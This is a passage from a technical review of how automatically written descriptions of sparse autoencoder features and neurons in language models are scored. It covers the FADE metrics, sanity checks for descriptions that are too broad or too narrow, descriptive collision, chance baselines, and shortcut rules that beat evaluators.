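| Descriptions | Clarity, 16,000 features | Clarity, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues' own | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Boggust and colleagues, shorter natural language | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Boggust and colleagues, longer natural language | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Boggust and colleagues, semantic regexes | 0.57 | 0.47 |

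In the same experiment, detection scores fell by no more than 0.01, so descriptions of the larger SAE's features were nearly as useful for recognising activating texts but much less useful for writing new ones. This fits the narrowness explanation, because random comparison texts rarely show that a description is too broad.

Features in larger SAEs may not be inherently worse. For the larger SAE, the descriptions by Puri and colleagues scored 0.17 higher on clarity than Neuronpedia's, so at least that much of Neuronpedia's shortfall comes from its descriptions.

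### Why layer 12 is difficult

Puri and colleagues also described neurons in four layers of Gemma 2 2B.

| Layer | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 25 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

Layer 12 had the lowest average clarity, responsiveness and purity, by margins far too large to be chance. Puri and colleagues inspected 50 random features by hand and found that those in layer 12 were highly polysemantic. Layer 20's lead may be partly due to their prompts, which they had tuned on that layer. Faithfulness was between 0.009 and 0.025 in every layer, too close to zero to rank them.

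Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that layer 12 can be difficult for another reason. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) applied the four scores to transcoders for the same model. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input instead of reproducing the input itself. They scored about 250 features in each of ten layers. Descriptions written by the earlier FADE method had their lowest clarity in layer 12, at 0.33, though layer 10 was close at 0.38. Yet their purity in layer 12 was 0.67, equal to the ten-layer average.

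Low clarity with ordinary purity suggests narrow features more than polysemantic ones. Golimblevskaia and colleagues likewise report that most features in layer 12 depend heavily on context and encode very specific patterns. These features were not easy to describe even though the layer is sparse, with only about six transcoder features active on each token, compared with 70 to 88 in layers 0 to 7.

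### Prompts and explainers

The next comparisons all use the smaller SAE, so the differences come from how the explainer worked.

| Change | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer: Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o mini | 0.39 → 0.58 | 0.56 → 0.78 | 0.35 → 0.70 |
| Explainer: GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o | 0.58 → 0.61 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 0.70 → 0.73 |
| Worked examples in the prompt: 0 to 20 | 0.53 → 0.61 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.70 → 0.73 |
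| Activating texts: 5 to 50 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| Activations: marked words to numbers | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 0.69 → 0.72 |

The choice of explainer matters most among the smallest models. Llama 3.2 1B often failed to follow the required output format, so its scores partly reflect unusable answers. The 3-billion-parameter version reached a clarity of 0.51, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 reached 0.54. GPT-4o's gain in clarity over GPT-4o mini is small enough that it could be due to the choice of features.

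Worked examples helped more clearly. Clarity rose from 0.53 with no examples to 0.57 with two and 0.60 with five, then hardly changed. Using 20 examples instead of two more than doubled the cost of writing a description. More activating texts also helped a little, for both neurons and SAE features. Going from 15 texts to 50 raised the clarity of SAE features by only another 0.03, while the number of tokens rose from about 960 to about 2,500.

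Choi and colleagues found that explainers do better when the activating words are marked than when each word comes with a number. Puri and colleagues found that explainers scored slightly higher with numbers, but they consider the difference statistically insignificant for both neurons and SAE features, so there is no strong reason to prefer either format. None of these changes had a clear effect on faithfulness, which stayed between 0.15 and 0.19 for every explainer except the smallest.

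### Descriptions from weights and circuits

If narrow features need more exact wording, an explainer may need better evidence than a list of texts with some words marked. Golimblevskaia and colleagues tried two ways to provide better evidence.

WeightLens describes a feature without using an explainer or a text collection. It compares the feature's input weights with the vector for every token in the vocabulary and keeps the tokens that stand out. It adds the tokens found for strongly connected features in earlier layers, then runs the model on each candidate token alone. The tokens that activate the feature become the description.

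CircuitLens is meant for features that depend on context. For each activating text, it calculates how much every earlier token contributed through the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. It hides the tokens that contributed little and groups the texts by the parts of the model involved. An explainer then describes each group and merges the descriptions. One feature in layer 12 seemed to fire on a puzzling mixture of words. Hiding the irrelevant tokens left references to things already mentioned or marked as definite, signalled by words such as "the", "this", "former" and "latter".

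The table gives averages over the ten layers. The two tests cover partly different features, so only rows from the same test are comparable.

| Test | Descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| WeightLens | Earlier FADE method | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| CircuitLens | CircuitLens, strongest texts from 2.3 billion tokens | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
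| CircuitLens | CircuitLens, whole activation range from 24 million tokens | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| CircuitLens | Earlier FADE method | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

WeightLens had higher clarity and lower purity than the earlier method in all ten layers, and the gain in clarity was as large as the loss in purity. A token that activates a feature without any context will probably also activate it in a generated text, but the feature may fire on many other things too. One feature in layer 3 fires on the token "receptor" and on Python code that draws plots. The word "plots" does not activate it in isolation, so WeightLens found only "receptor".

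The semantic regexes of Boggust and colleagues show a similar pattern. On the smaller Gemma SAE, they had much higher clarity than the shorter natural-language descriptions (0.57 against 0.34) but lower purity (0.58 against 0.69). Exact wording can evidently make a description too narrow, but it doesn't always do so. CircuitLens raised clarity by 0.19 without lowering average purity when it used the strongest texts from the large collection.

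CircuitLens scored much lower with the small collection, but the way texts were chosen had also changed. They now came from the feature's whole activation range, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues believe gives a truer picture of how a feature behaves. FADE tests rare features mostly on their strongest activations, so covering the weaker ones does little to raise a description's score. The lower scores may therefore partly reflect how FADE tests descriptions.

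These results also help distinguish bad descriptions from features that are hard to describe. In layer 15, CircuitLens raised clarity from 0.49 to 0.79 on the same features, so the earlier descriptions were largely responsible for the lower score. In layer 12, it raised clarity only from 0.17 to 0.27. Either those features are hard to describe briefly, or no method tried so far gives the explainer the right evidence. WeightLens found descriptions for 32.7 percent of the Gemma features, and Neuronpedia's descriptions of the remaining features were also poor.

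No method improved faithfulness, which averaged about 0.04. Expanding the WeightLens descriptions with the tokens that each feature promotes left faithfulness unchanged and lowered clarity to 0.56, although lists of promoted tokens had scored best on faithfulness for SAE features. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the low scores to redundancy in the model, which they think makes steering a single transcoder feature ineffective. They suggest steering groups of features or whole circuits instead. If they are right, better descriptions cannot raise this score much.

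### Reusing a description in another model

In September 2026, *SharedSAE* used the four scores to test whether a feature description written once could serve all the models that share the feature. It tested 100 features in four language models of one to two billion parameters, and counted a description as reliable in a model only if its clarity there was at least 0.9.

Only about 10.6 percent of description-model pairs passed, compared with 4.1 to 10.2 percent for SAEs trained on each model separately. This suggests the shared features were about as easy to describe as ordinary ones, but the published averages cover only the small, unusually clear minority that passed. If each separate SAE also contributed about 100 features, its averages are based on roughly four to ten descriptions.

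The shared features' average clarity of 0.98 is a result of the filter. Their purity was only 0.46, within 0.1 of the figures for the separate SAEs. Most of these descriptions can therefore be used to generate texts that reliably activate the feature, but do not cover everything else that activates it strongly.

Descriptions often carried over between models. About 17.2 percent passed in at least one model, which implies that these passed in about 2.5 of the four models on average. Without the filter, the clarity, responsiveness and purity scores of shared descriptions each correlated at about 0.92 or more between pairs of models. Faithfulness scores correlated at 0.37, so the same feature seems to respond to similar texts in different models but to have less similar effects on what they write.

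### Stronger explainers and evaluators

Boggust and colleagues repeated part of their study on 520 GPT-2 features with GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o mini, as both explainer and evaluator.

| Descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter natural language | 0.45 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.90 | 0.73 → 0.84 |
| Longer natural language | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.88 → 0.91 | 0.81 → 0.86 |
| Semantic regexes | 0.69 → 0.68 | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.68 → 0.74 |

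They conclude that the relative results stay the same and that the gains are uniform and within the noise. The numbers do not support this for the shorter descriptions, which gained 0.14 in clarity. With 520 features and the reported standard deviations, the margin of error for a difference in clarity is only about 0.045. The semantic regexes' lead over these descriptions in clarity shrank from 0.24 to 0.09, and in responsiveness they went from nearly tied to 0.06 behind. A ranking of description methods may therefore hold only for the models used to produce it.

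GPT-4o replaced both the explainer and the evaluator at once, so the experiment can't show whether the shorter descriptions became better or the evaluator made better use of them. Puri and colleagues made the same upgrade to the explainer alone, and clarity rose by just 0.03, but they used a different model's features and a different prompt. All the explainers in these two comparisons date from 2024, so neither shows how much of the clarity gap for narrow features a current model would close.

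## Can the scores detect a description that is too broad, too narrow or shared by many features?

Making a correct description broader or narrower should lower its score. Oikarinen and colleagues (ICML 2025) built two sanity checks on this principle and applied them to 18 measures of how well a description matches a feature. Only five measures clearly passed both checks.

### Removing and adding concept labels

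Each test starts with a neuron, its best description, and labels that show which inputs contain the described concept. In the missing-labels test, Oikarinen and colleagues delete each positive label with a probability of one half to simulate a description that is too narrow, like "dog" for the pets neuron. In the extra-labels test, they add positive labels to random inputs until the number of positive labels doubles, to simulate a description that is too broad. A measure passes if, in every test, the score falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 for more than 90 percent of neurons.

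The tests covered real neurons in vision and language models, and simulated neurons that fire exactly when the concept is present. The table shows the share of real neurons whose score fell. AUC and average precision each appear twice because there are two ways to rank the texts. FADE ranks them by activation and checks the ranking against the concept labels. The other way is to rank them by how well they fit the description and check that ranking against the feature's firing.

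| Measure | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 100% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Passes |
| Average precision, ranked by fit | 96% | 99% | Passes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| Overlap (IoU) | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| Average precision, ranked by activation (purity) | 99% | 96% | Borderline |
| AUC, ranked by activation (clarity, responsiveness) | 53% | 100% | Too lenient on narrow descriptions |
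| Description precision | 46% | 100% | Too lenient on narrow descriptions |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% | Too lenient on narrow descriptions |
| Description recall | 99% | 0% | Too lenient on broad descriptions |
| AUC, ranked by fit | 95% | 59% | Too lenient on broad descriptions |
| Balanced accuracy (detection) | 99% | 54% | Too lenient on broad descriptions |
| Correlation on top and random texts (simulation) | 88% | 60% | Too lenient on broad descriptions |

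F1 is the harmonic mean of description precision and description recall, so it is high only when both are high. Four of the five measures missing from the table fail, and the fifth, a form of mutual information, is borderline.

Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the checks with categories from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, because a random half of a concept's labels is not much like a real narrower concept. The same five measures passed. Balanced accuracy fell for 65 percent of neurons when the description became too broad, compared with none before, but this is still well short of 90 percent. Real parent categories are often more than twice as large as the concept, which probably makes the error easier to detect.

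### Why the AUC hardly moves for rare concepts

The table compares three descriptions of a hypothetical feature that fires with equal strength on 100 of 100,000 texts. The exact description fits only those 100, the narrow one fits only 50 of them, and the broad one fits all 100 plus 100 others. Each formula is applied to all 100,000 texts, and ties count as half wins.

| Formula | Exact | Narrow | Broad |
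|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.50 |
| Detection | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Purity | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The narrow description moves 50 firing texts into the comparison group, which also contains 99,900 silent texts. Each remaining concept text still has a higher activation than 99,900 of the 99,950 texts in the comparison group, so the AUC is 0.99975. If the feature fires on a share γ of all texts, leaving half of those texts unlabeled lowers responsiveness by γ/(2 − γ), which is close to zero for any rare concept.

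Detection has the opposite weakness. The broad description makes the evaluator wrongly accept only 100 of the texts that don't activate the feature, or about 0.1 percent of them.

Purity falls when a description is too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues still rate its formula as borderline, because it fails for a concept present in half of all texts. Doubling the number of texts labelled with that concept means every text is labelled, so any ranking gets a perfect score. SAE features rarely fire often enough for this to matter.

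Passing both checks does not make a measure good. In a separate experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues took neurons whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of image classifiers, and tested how well each measure ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones. Pearson correlation did best, with an average of 0.88 out of 1. The AUC ranked by activation reached 0.76 and the purity formula 0.69. The purity formula may have scored lower because average precision ranked by activation is higher for common concepts, regardless of the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that hidden neurons may differ from output neurons.

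### What the checks imply for FADE

Clarity and responsiveness are rescaled versions of an AUC that fails the missing-labels test, and purity uses the borderline measure. But FADE doesn't compute these scores on a random sample of text, so the test results don't directly apply to them.

The feature from the earlier example, which fires on one sentence in a thousand, fires on about 52 of FADE's 500 sampled texts, so its concept is no longer rare in the sample. A description that fits half of the firing texts gets a responsiveness of about 0.95 and a purity of about 0.5. Responsiveness falls this time, but not enough to reveal the fault.

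The sampling can also hide a description that is too broad, as it probably did with "belt". Suppose the description fits the 5,400 sentences in the evaluation set on which the feature fires, plus 5,400 on which it does not. FADE draws only about one in 12,000 of the sentences on which the feature does not fire, so nearly two thirds of samples will contain none of the extra 5,400. In those samples, responsiveness and purity will both be 1.

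Oikarinen and colleagues found the same effect with Pearson correlation. Correlation passes both checks on a uniform sample but fails the extra-labels test when half of the texts come from the top 0.2 percent of activations. They suggest correcting for the uneven sampling, for instance by weighting each text by the number of texts it represents. For a rare feature, this correction would be very noisy. The description's true precision is 0.5, but the estimate would be 1 if the sample contained none of the extra sentences and about 0.3 if it contained one.

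Clarity avoids this problem because the evaluator writes the concept texts. If a description is twice as broad as the feature, its texts should activate the feature only about half the time. The labels for clarity are always incomplete, since some ordinary sentences in the comparison group also show the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that such data requires a measure insensitive to missing labels, but that this kind of measure can't detect an overly narrow description and should not be used alone. They recommend pairing it with a test of description recall on natural text, as Huang and colleagues did when they combined the two into an F1 score.

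Low clarity with high purity suggests that a description is too broad, and the opposite pattern suggests that it is too narrow. Responsiveness adds little to the detection of either fault.

### Why broad descriptions keep getting high scores

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, attribute the preference for broad descriptions to OpenAI's simulation score, which depends disproportionately on recall. Their example closely resembles the "don't stop" feature described earlier, where a description that covers every "stop" gets a high score. They expect the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

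Gao and colleagues considered it far too expensive to measure the precision of descriptions directly with GPT-4, because the evaluator would have to run on a large amount of ordinary text. So they used short token patterns instead of English descriptions. For each text that activates the feature, their program finds the shortest ending that still activates it at least half as strongly. It then replaces each token in that ending with padding to see which ones matter, and turns those that don't into wildcards. It builds the patterns from up to 16 activating texts and measures recall on another 16.

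No language model has to read the text to check such a pattern, so measuring precision takes little compute. The patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56 for one feature, and 0.06 and 0.05 for another. They can specify that "stop" must follow "don't", but they can't express a theme or a tone. SAEs with more features and fewer of them active at once were generally the easiest to describe this way. But Puri and colleagues found lower clarity in the larger of their two SAEs, so narrow features may be harder to describe in a short phrase but not harder to describe in general.

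The bias persists in recent work. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall et al., 2026) classifies text as human or AI-written using SAE features, so that people can inspect the reasons for a decision. Its main experiments keep only features whose descriptions score above 0.7 on a test in which a language model predicts how strongly each document activates the feature. One feature that counts towards "AI-written" in the peer-review detector has the description "the word 'thorough'", which scores 0.89. If a feature like this fired only on certain uses of the word, a reviewer accused of using AI would get a misleading explanation.

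To check for this, Dugan and colleagues asked language models to convert some of their descriptions into regular expressions (formal search patterns) and compared the matches with the features' activations. About half of the descriptions were nearly perfect, with an F1 of at least 99.5 percent, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The researchers call the test informal and don't say how many features it covered. The conversion may have caused some of the errors, and the method suits only descriptions of wording.

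The paper's example is a feature that fires on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears in any other position in the dataset, the description "the word 'Tom'" will get a perfect score, and no selection of texts from that dataset can reveal that it is too broad. A clarity test probably would, since an evaluator writing texts about Tom is unlikely to put "Hello" before his name every time.

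### Harder negatives

When a dataset contains texts that would reveal a flaw in a description, an evaluator can search for them. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) use a similarity search to find sentences that are close to the activating ones but do not activate the feature. For the "don't stop" feature, a sentence about a bus stop would be a more useful negative example than one about tax law. Ma and colleagues also propose a structured format for descriptions, because they find that ordinary descriptions tend to be too broad and to ignore polysemanticity.

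In a later study, *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to features that supposedly represent reasoning. Such a feature may respond only to wording that often accompanies reasoning, so they test for this by inserting tokens into text and using a language model to find counterexamples.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows how far a score can drop with harder negatives, which are texts on which the feature did not fire but a similar one did. The averages below cover 100 random features from a standard SAE in each of eight models, and a score of 0.5 is chance.

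| Explainer and evaluator | AUC, random negatives | AUC, harder negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen writes, Mistral tests | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mistral writes, Qwen tests | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Between 30 and 40 percent of the advantage over chance disappeared. The descriptions still helped the evaluator tell a feature from its neighbours, but much of the original score came from easy comparisons. The explainers had seen only activating texts, so showing them near misses as well might improve the descriptions.

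Scores from the harder test are not directly comparable across features, because a feature with many close neighbours faces more difficult negatives than an isolated one. They also don't measure how often a description would be wrong on ordinary text. It therefore makes sense to report scores for both kinds of negatives.

### One description for many features

A description may be accurate for a feature and equally accurate for many others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this descriptive collision. McCann studied labels that human experts had written for the Sparse Feature Circuits project, describing SAE features of Gemma 2 2B and the small open model Pythia 70M.

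The 722 features have only 235 distinct labels. About 82 percent of the features share their label with at least one other, and 101 of them have the label "plural nouns". (McCann gives the original counts as 470 and 277 and mentions one duplicate, which would leave 746 features. The paper doesn't account for the other 24.)

McCann also calculates how much a label reveals about which feature it belongs to. Let *N* be the number of features and *n*ₐ the number with label *a*. Then

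- uncertainty before reading the label = log₂ *N* = 9.50 bits;
- uncertainty after reading it = Σₐ (*n*ₐ / *N*) · log₂ *n*ₐ = 2.85 bits.

On average, the label therefore supplies 6.65 bits, or 70 percent of the information needed to identify the feature. The remaining uncertainty of 2.85 bits is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for 0.93 of those 2.85 bits, so the average depends heavily on one label.

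These numbers make the problem look larger than it is. The features come from two models and many layers, and the 101 "plural nouns" features are spread across 18 combinations of layer and component. Researchers already identify a feature by its model, layer and index, so they don't need a label to distinguish a Gemma feature from a Pythia feature. The label only has to describe what the feature responds to, and the same label can be correct for two features that both respond to plural nouns.

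The corpus isn't a random sample of features either. The 15 most common labels all concern singular and plural forms or the words "he" and "she", which suggests that the annotators concentrated on a few grammatical tasks. McCann expects machine-written descriptions to collide at least as often, but did not measure this. McCann counts only identical strings, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different labels in the human corpus. Longer machine-written descriptions may therefore seem to collide less even if they mean the same thing.

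The stronger evidence comes from features with the same label in the same layer and component, such as ten labeled "she" and nine labeled "promotes plural verb forms". Someone who wants to switch off one of these features can't tell from the label which to choose. The annotators' notes also show that some labels are too broad. The annotators noted that various "plural nouns" features fire in algebra, in scientific contexts or in several languages, but left these differences out of the label.

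In such cases the shared label is a sign of low description precision, and clarity should detect it, as with the four "make" features described earlier. But if all the features fire on every plural noun, the label is accurate and clarity will be high. McCann proves that detection gives the same score to two features with the same description and identical firing patterns, but it is hard to see why the scores should differ.

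### Scoring whether a description tells features apart

McCann proposes a discrimination score for cases where telling features apart matters. For each feature *f*, take the *k* other features whose sets of activating texts overlap most with its own. For each neighbour *g*, draw *m* pairs of texts, where *f* fires on *t*⁺ but *g* does not, and *g* fires on *t*⁻ but *f* does not. The evaluator reads only the description of *f* and estimates how likely the feature is to fire on each text. The score is

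- discrimination = share of pairs in which *t*⁺ gets a higher estimate than *t*⁻.

A description that fits both features equally well should score about 0.5, but only if the estimates are finely graded. If the evaluator answers just "yes" or "no", many pairs will tie, and the formula counts a tie as a loss. As with clarity, ties should count as half wins.

With *k* = 8 and *m* = 4, McCann estimates that the score takes roughly 32 times as much computation as a detection score, apparently counting a detection score as one call to the evaluator. The 32 pairs contain 64 texts, fewer than the 200 that Paulo and colleagues used to test one description by detection. If the evaluator can rate several texts per request, the two tests should take about the same amount of computation, apart from finding the neighbours. McCann hasn't yet tried the score on any features, though the harder negatives in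 *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* make for a similar test.

McCann also suggests dividing the detection score by the number of features that share the description, which takes less compute but has serious flaws. A "plural nouns" description with a detection score of 0.90 would drop to about 0.009 if shared by about 100 features, while a meaningless but unique description would keep its chance score of 0.5. Adding a single word to a shared description would remove the penalty, and labelling features in another model could increase it.

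A low discrimination score may also be caused by the SAE. Kim and colleagues describe incoherent splitting, in which two features divide one concept without any meaningful boundary. For example, each might fire on an arbitrary subset of mathematical terms. Each feature appears to have a single meaning, so testing features one at a time does not reveal the split. The description "mathematics" might get a low clarity score, because many texts generated from it would activate only the other feature, but the same would happen if the description were too broad.

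Kim and colleagues therefore start their diagnosis with pairs of similar features. An expert compares the texts that activate each feature and decides whether the two features represent different sub-concepts. If so, a better description can separate them. Otherwise, only a list of the individual terms could separate them, and Kim and colleagues suggest retraining the SAE.

### Several descriptions for one feature

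A polysemantic feature has the reverse problem, since an accurate description would have to list all its meanings. McCann cites Han and colleagues (2025), who keep several descriptions for each feature. A description of only one meaning typically scores high on responsiveness but low on purity, so purity is more useful for checking whether a list is complete.

Each item in a list also needs its own score. Suppose an explainer lists three correct meanings and a fourth that never activates the feature. If the evaluator writes the same number of texts for each, the clarity of the whole list will be about 0.75. That would be a respectable score for a single description, so it would hide the error. Separate scores would be about 1 for each of the three correct meanings and about 0 for the fourth.

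Without a limit, an explainer could raise purity by listing everything in the activating texts. A reasonable rule would be to keep a listed item only if, on texts the explainer has not seen, it scores well on clarity and fits some activating texts that the other items do not.

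## What should a score be compared with?

A description that carries no information about a feature can still get a purity of 0.96, so each of the four FADE scores should be compared with what an uninformative description would get on the same texts. This baseline differs from score to score. Comparison with a rule that ignores the description shows how well the answers can be guessed from the test material alone, and comparison with an untrained model shows how much of a score is unrelated to what the model learned.

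### What an uninformative description scores

Suppose the evaluator's ratings have no connection with the feature's activations. The AUC then lands near 0.5, and the absolute value makes the score slightly positive whichever side it falls on. With *m* concept texts, *n* other texts and no ties, the average clarity or responsiveness is roughly

- chance level ≈ 0.8 · √((*m* + *n* + 1) / (3*mn*)).

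For the clarity score, *n* is in the millions, so the chance level depends only on the number of generated texts. It is about 0.15 with ten texts and about 0.05 with a hundred.

The chance level of purity is roughly the share of concept texts in the sample, because in a random ranking they make up about that share of the texts above any threshold. For rare concepts it is slightly higher than that share, since a single concept text near the top by luck raises the average. The table shows the chance levels for a FADE sample of 500 texts and a neuron whose activations all differ.

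| Concept texts among the 500 | Responsiveness by chance | Purity by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 250 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 480 | 0.11 | 0.96 |

The last row could be the description "contains the letter e", which would get a purity of about 0.96 for any unrelated feature. Even a feature that fires most strongly on the 20 texts without an "e" would get 0.87. The problem shows up in responsiveness, which stays near 0.1, and in clarity, because generated texts contain the letter no more reliably than ordinary ones.

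Ties lower the chance level of responsiveness for SAE features. If a feature does not activate on 448 of the 500 texts and ties count as half wins, the chance level with 15 concept texts falls from 0.12 to about 0.06. The chance level of purity hardly changes.

Published purity averages are well above these levels. In the GPT-4o run that Puri and colleagues used to compare evaluators, about 7.5 percent of the ratings were clear matches, excluding partial matches. Random rankings would therefore have an average purity below 0.1, but Neuronpedia's descriptions of such features averaged 0.56 to 0.60. A simple correction for an individual description is (purity − share) / (1 − share), where share is the fraction of clear matches among the remaining ratings. The corrected score is about 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

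Faithfulness has a chance level above zero because it uses the best of several settings. Suppose steering has no effect, 2 percent of continuations fit the description anyway, and each of the seven settings produces 50 independent continuations. On average, one continuation fits at factor zero and about 2.5 fit at the best setting. The score is then about 1.5/49, or 0.03. The chance level rises with the share of continuations that fit without steering.

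| Continuations that fit without steering | Faithfulness by chance |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.18 |
| 96% | 0.64 |

FADE's threshold of 0.5 for clarity and responsiveness normally keeps descriptions like "contains the letter e" out of this test. Without it, features with such descriptions would seem to affect the output strongly. Using fewer continuations also raises the chance level, which is about 0.04 at a base rate of 2 percent with the ten texts and four factors that Boggust and colleagues used. But if the subject model always picks the most likely next token, a feature with no effect produces the same text at every setting and scores exactly 0.

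Puri and colleagues report neuron averages between 0.009 and 0.025, no higher than this kind of luck could produce. These averages are therefore no evidence that steering the neurons had any effect, unless untested neurons were counted as zeros, which would have lowered the averages. The averages for SAE features, mostly between 0.15 and 0.21, are too high for luck to explain if the features' concepts are rare in unsteered text.

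So a report should give purity alongside responsiveness, or at least the share of concept texts, and faithfulness alongside the share of continuations that fit at factor zero. It should also give the number of concept texts with responsiveness, since a score of 0.2 is unremarkable with five concept texts but well above chance with 50.

### Shuffled descriptions

This arithmetic assumes that wrong descriptions are wrong at random, but real errors are not random. For example, differences in style and length can raise a neuron's clarity well above these levels. The practical check is to give each feature another feature's description and rerun the whole pipeline. Only the match between feature and description changes, so the shuffled score includes the effects of style, length and sampling.

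The TF-IDF and promoted-token baselines cannot replace this control because both are based on the feature itself, so they don't show what a wrong description would score.

Shuffling descriptions makes the control score too high when many features share a description. If 100 features in a set are all described as "plural nouns", some of them will receive the right description by accident. Choosing the replacement from features that fire on different texts avoids this, but it also makes the control slightly easier to beat.

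### Rules that never read the description

Giving an evaluator a shuffled description shows how well it scores with the wrong information. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) measured how well a simple rule can score with no description.

The largest test used fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random SAE features of GPT-2 small. In fuzzing, the evaluator judges whether marked tokens fit the description. Neuronpedia had cut each activating text to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak was the ninth token, the centre, in 91.3 percent of these texts. The correct marks therefore almost always included the centre, while the marks on the non-activating texts almost never did. Chen's rule answers "yes" if the centre token is marked and ignores everything else.

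| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Centre token marked or not | 0.979 |
| Number of marked tokens | 0.969 |
| Language-model evaluators, average | 0.838 |

The second rule, counting marks, works because the non-activating texts had more marks than the activating ones, averaging 3.6 against 1.9. A newer set of 27 runs on Gemma features used longer texts with the peak at any position, and the centre rule dropped to 0.552. Counting marks still reached 0.981, while the language models reached 0.794.

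Neuronpedia did not store which tokens it had marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version had been used. A wrong guess would change where the marks fall on non-activating texts. If those positions were random, the centre rule would score 0.880 and beat the evaluators on only 523 of 1,001 runs. The rule that counts marks doesn't depend on their positions, so it is the safer evidence.

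OpenAI's simulation data has a different weakness. Its files list each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first. Chen predicted high activation on every token of those five texts and none elsewhere. Over 400 neurons, these predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions. Chen devised this rule after looking at the data, and GPT-4 could not have used it because it was not given the order of the texts.

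The result does show how little a simulation score may depend on finding the right tokens. A prediction that gives every token in a text the same number can correlate with the activations by at most

- η = √(variation between the texts' average activations / total variation).

On OpenAI's data η averages 0.288, so someone who knew only each neuron's average activation in each text, and not which tokens activated it, could outscore GPT-4. Chen suggests also reporting the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's average from both the predictions and the activations.

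### Did the evaluators take the shortcut?

A rule's high score doesn't prove that the language models used the same cue. Very few items can test this, because the cue and the right answer nearly always agree. Chen found that each of three evaluators accepted nine or ten of 11 activating texts with an unmarked centre and rejected all five non-activating texts with a marked centre. These few cases give no sign that the evaluators relied on the centre. However, the evaluators tended to be more accurate on features where the counting rule was more accurate, which might mean that they used the number of marks or just that some features are easier.

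Chen also built test material without the position cue by cutting 64-token windows from ordinary web text, with the peak at a random position. The best fixed position, chosen in hindsight, scored only 0.015 on these windows. The main evaluator was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

| Evaluator, on 49 features | True description | Shuffled description |
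|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Both evaluators clearly used the descriptions. About 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from ranking tokens within a window, and knowing the window's overall activity could not have produced that part. Chen proposes treating a score as evidence about a description only if it beats the best rule that ignores the description and falls to that rule's level or below after shuffling. Jev met this standard on these windows.

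On Neuronpedia's centred texts, Jev's average was 0.478, and 44 of the 49 features scored higher there than on the new windows. The cue may have inflated the scores on the centred texts, but the gap may also be due to the new windows being longer and including a larger share of random texts. The order of the features changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.732 between the two sets. In a test planned in advance, Chen did not find that the cue had reordered the features. However, the test could have missed a reordering, because in simulations it detected one only when the cue made up at least about 60 percent of the score.

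### Which cues FADE avoids

FADE's evaluator rates whole sentences that are not cropped around the feature's peak and have no marks to count or locate. SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs, does crop its texts that way, but Chen notes that it shows them unmarked for detection, so the centre rule cannot be applied. FADE also takes the texts for writing descriptions and the texts for testing them from separate parts of the Pile. By contrast, Chen found that delphi, EleutherAI's software for detection and fuzzing, had already shown the explainer 10 of the 50 activating test texts for each feature.

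Sentence length may also affect the score, because longer sentences tend to have higher maximum activations. For many neurons, a rule that rated long sentences 2 and short ones 0 would probably score above chance on responsiveness. A description such as "formal legal language" could score higher for the same reason if legal sentences are longer than average. Anyone with the activations can check this by computing the AUC for sentence length alone, without a language model.

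The order of the texts could matter too. The evaluator rates 15 at a time, so if they were sorted by activation, one batch would contain only the texts with the strongest activations, and what those texts share could affect the ratings. A reimplementation should shuffle the 500 texts before batching them.

### Features of a model that has learned nothing

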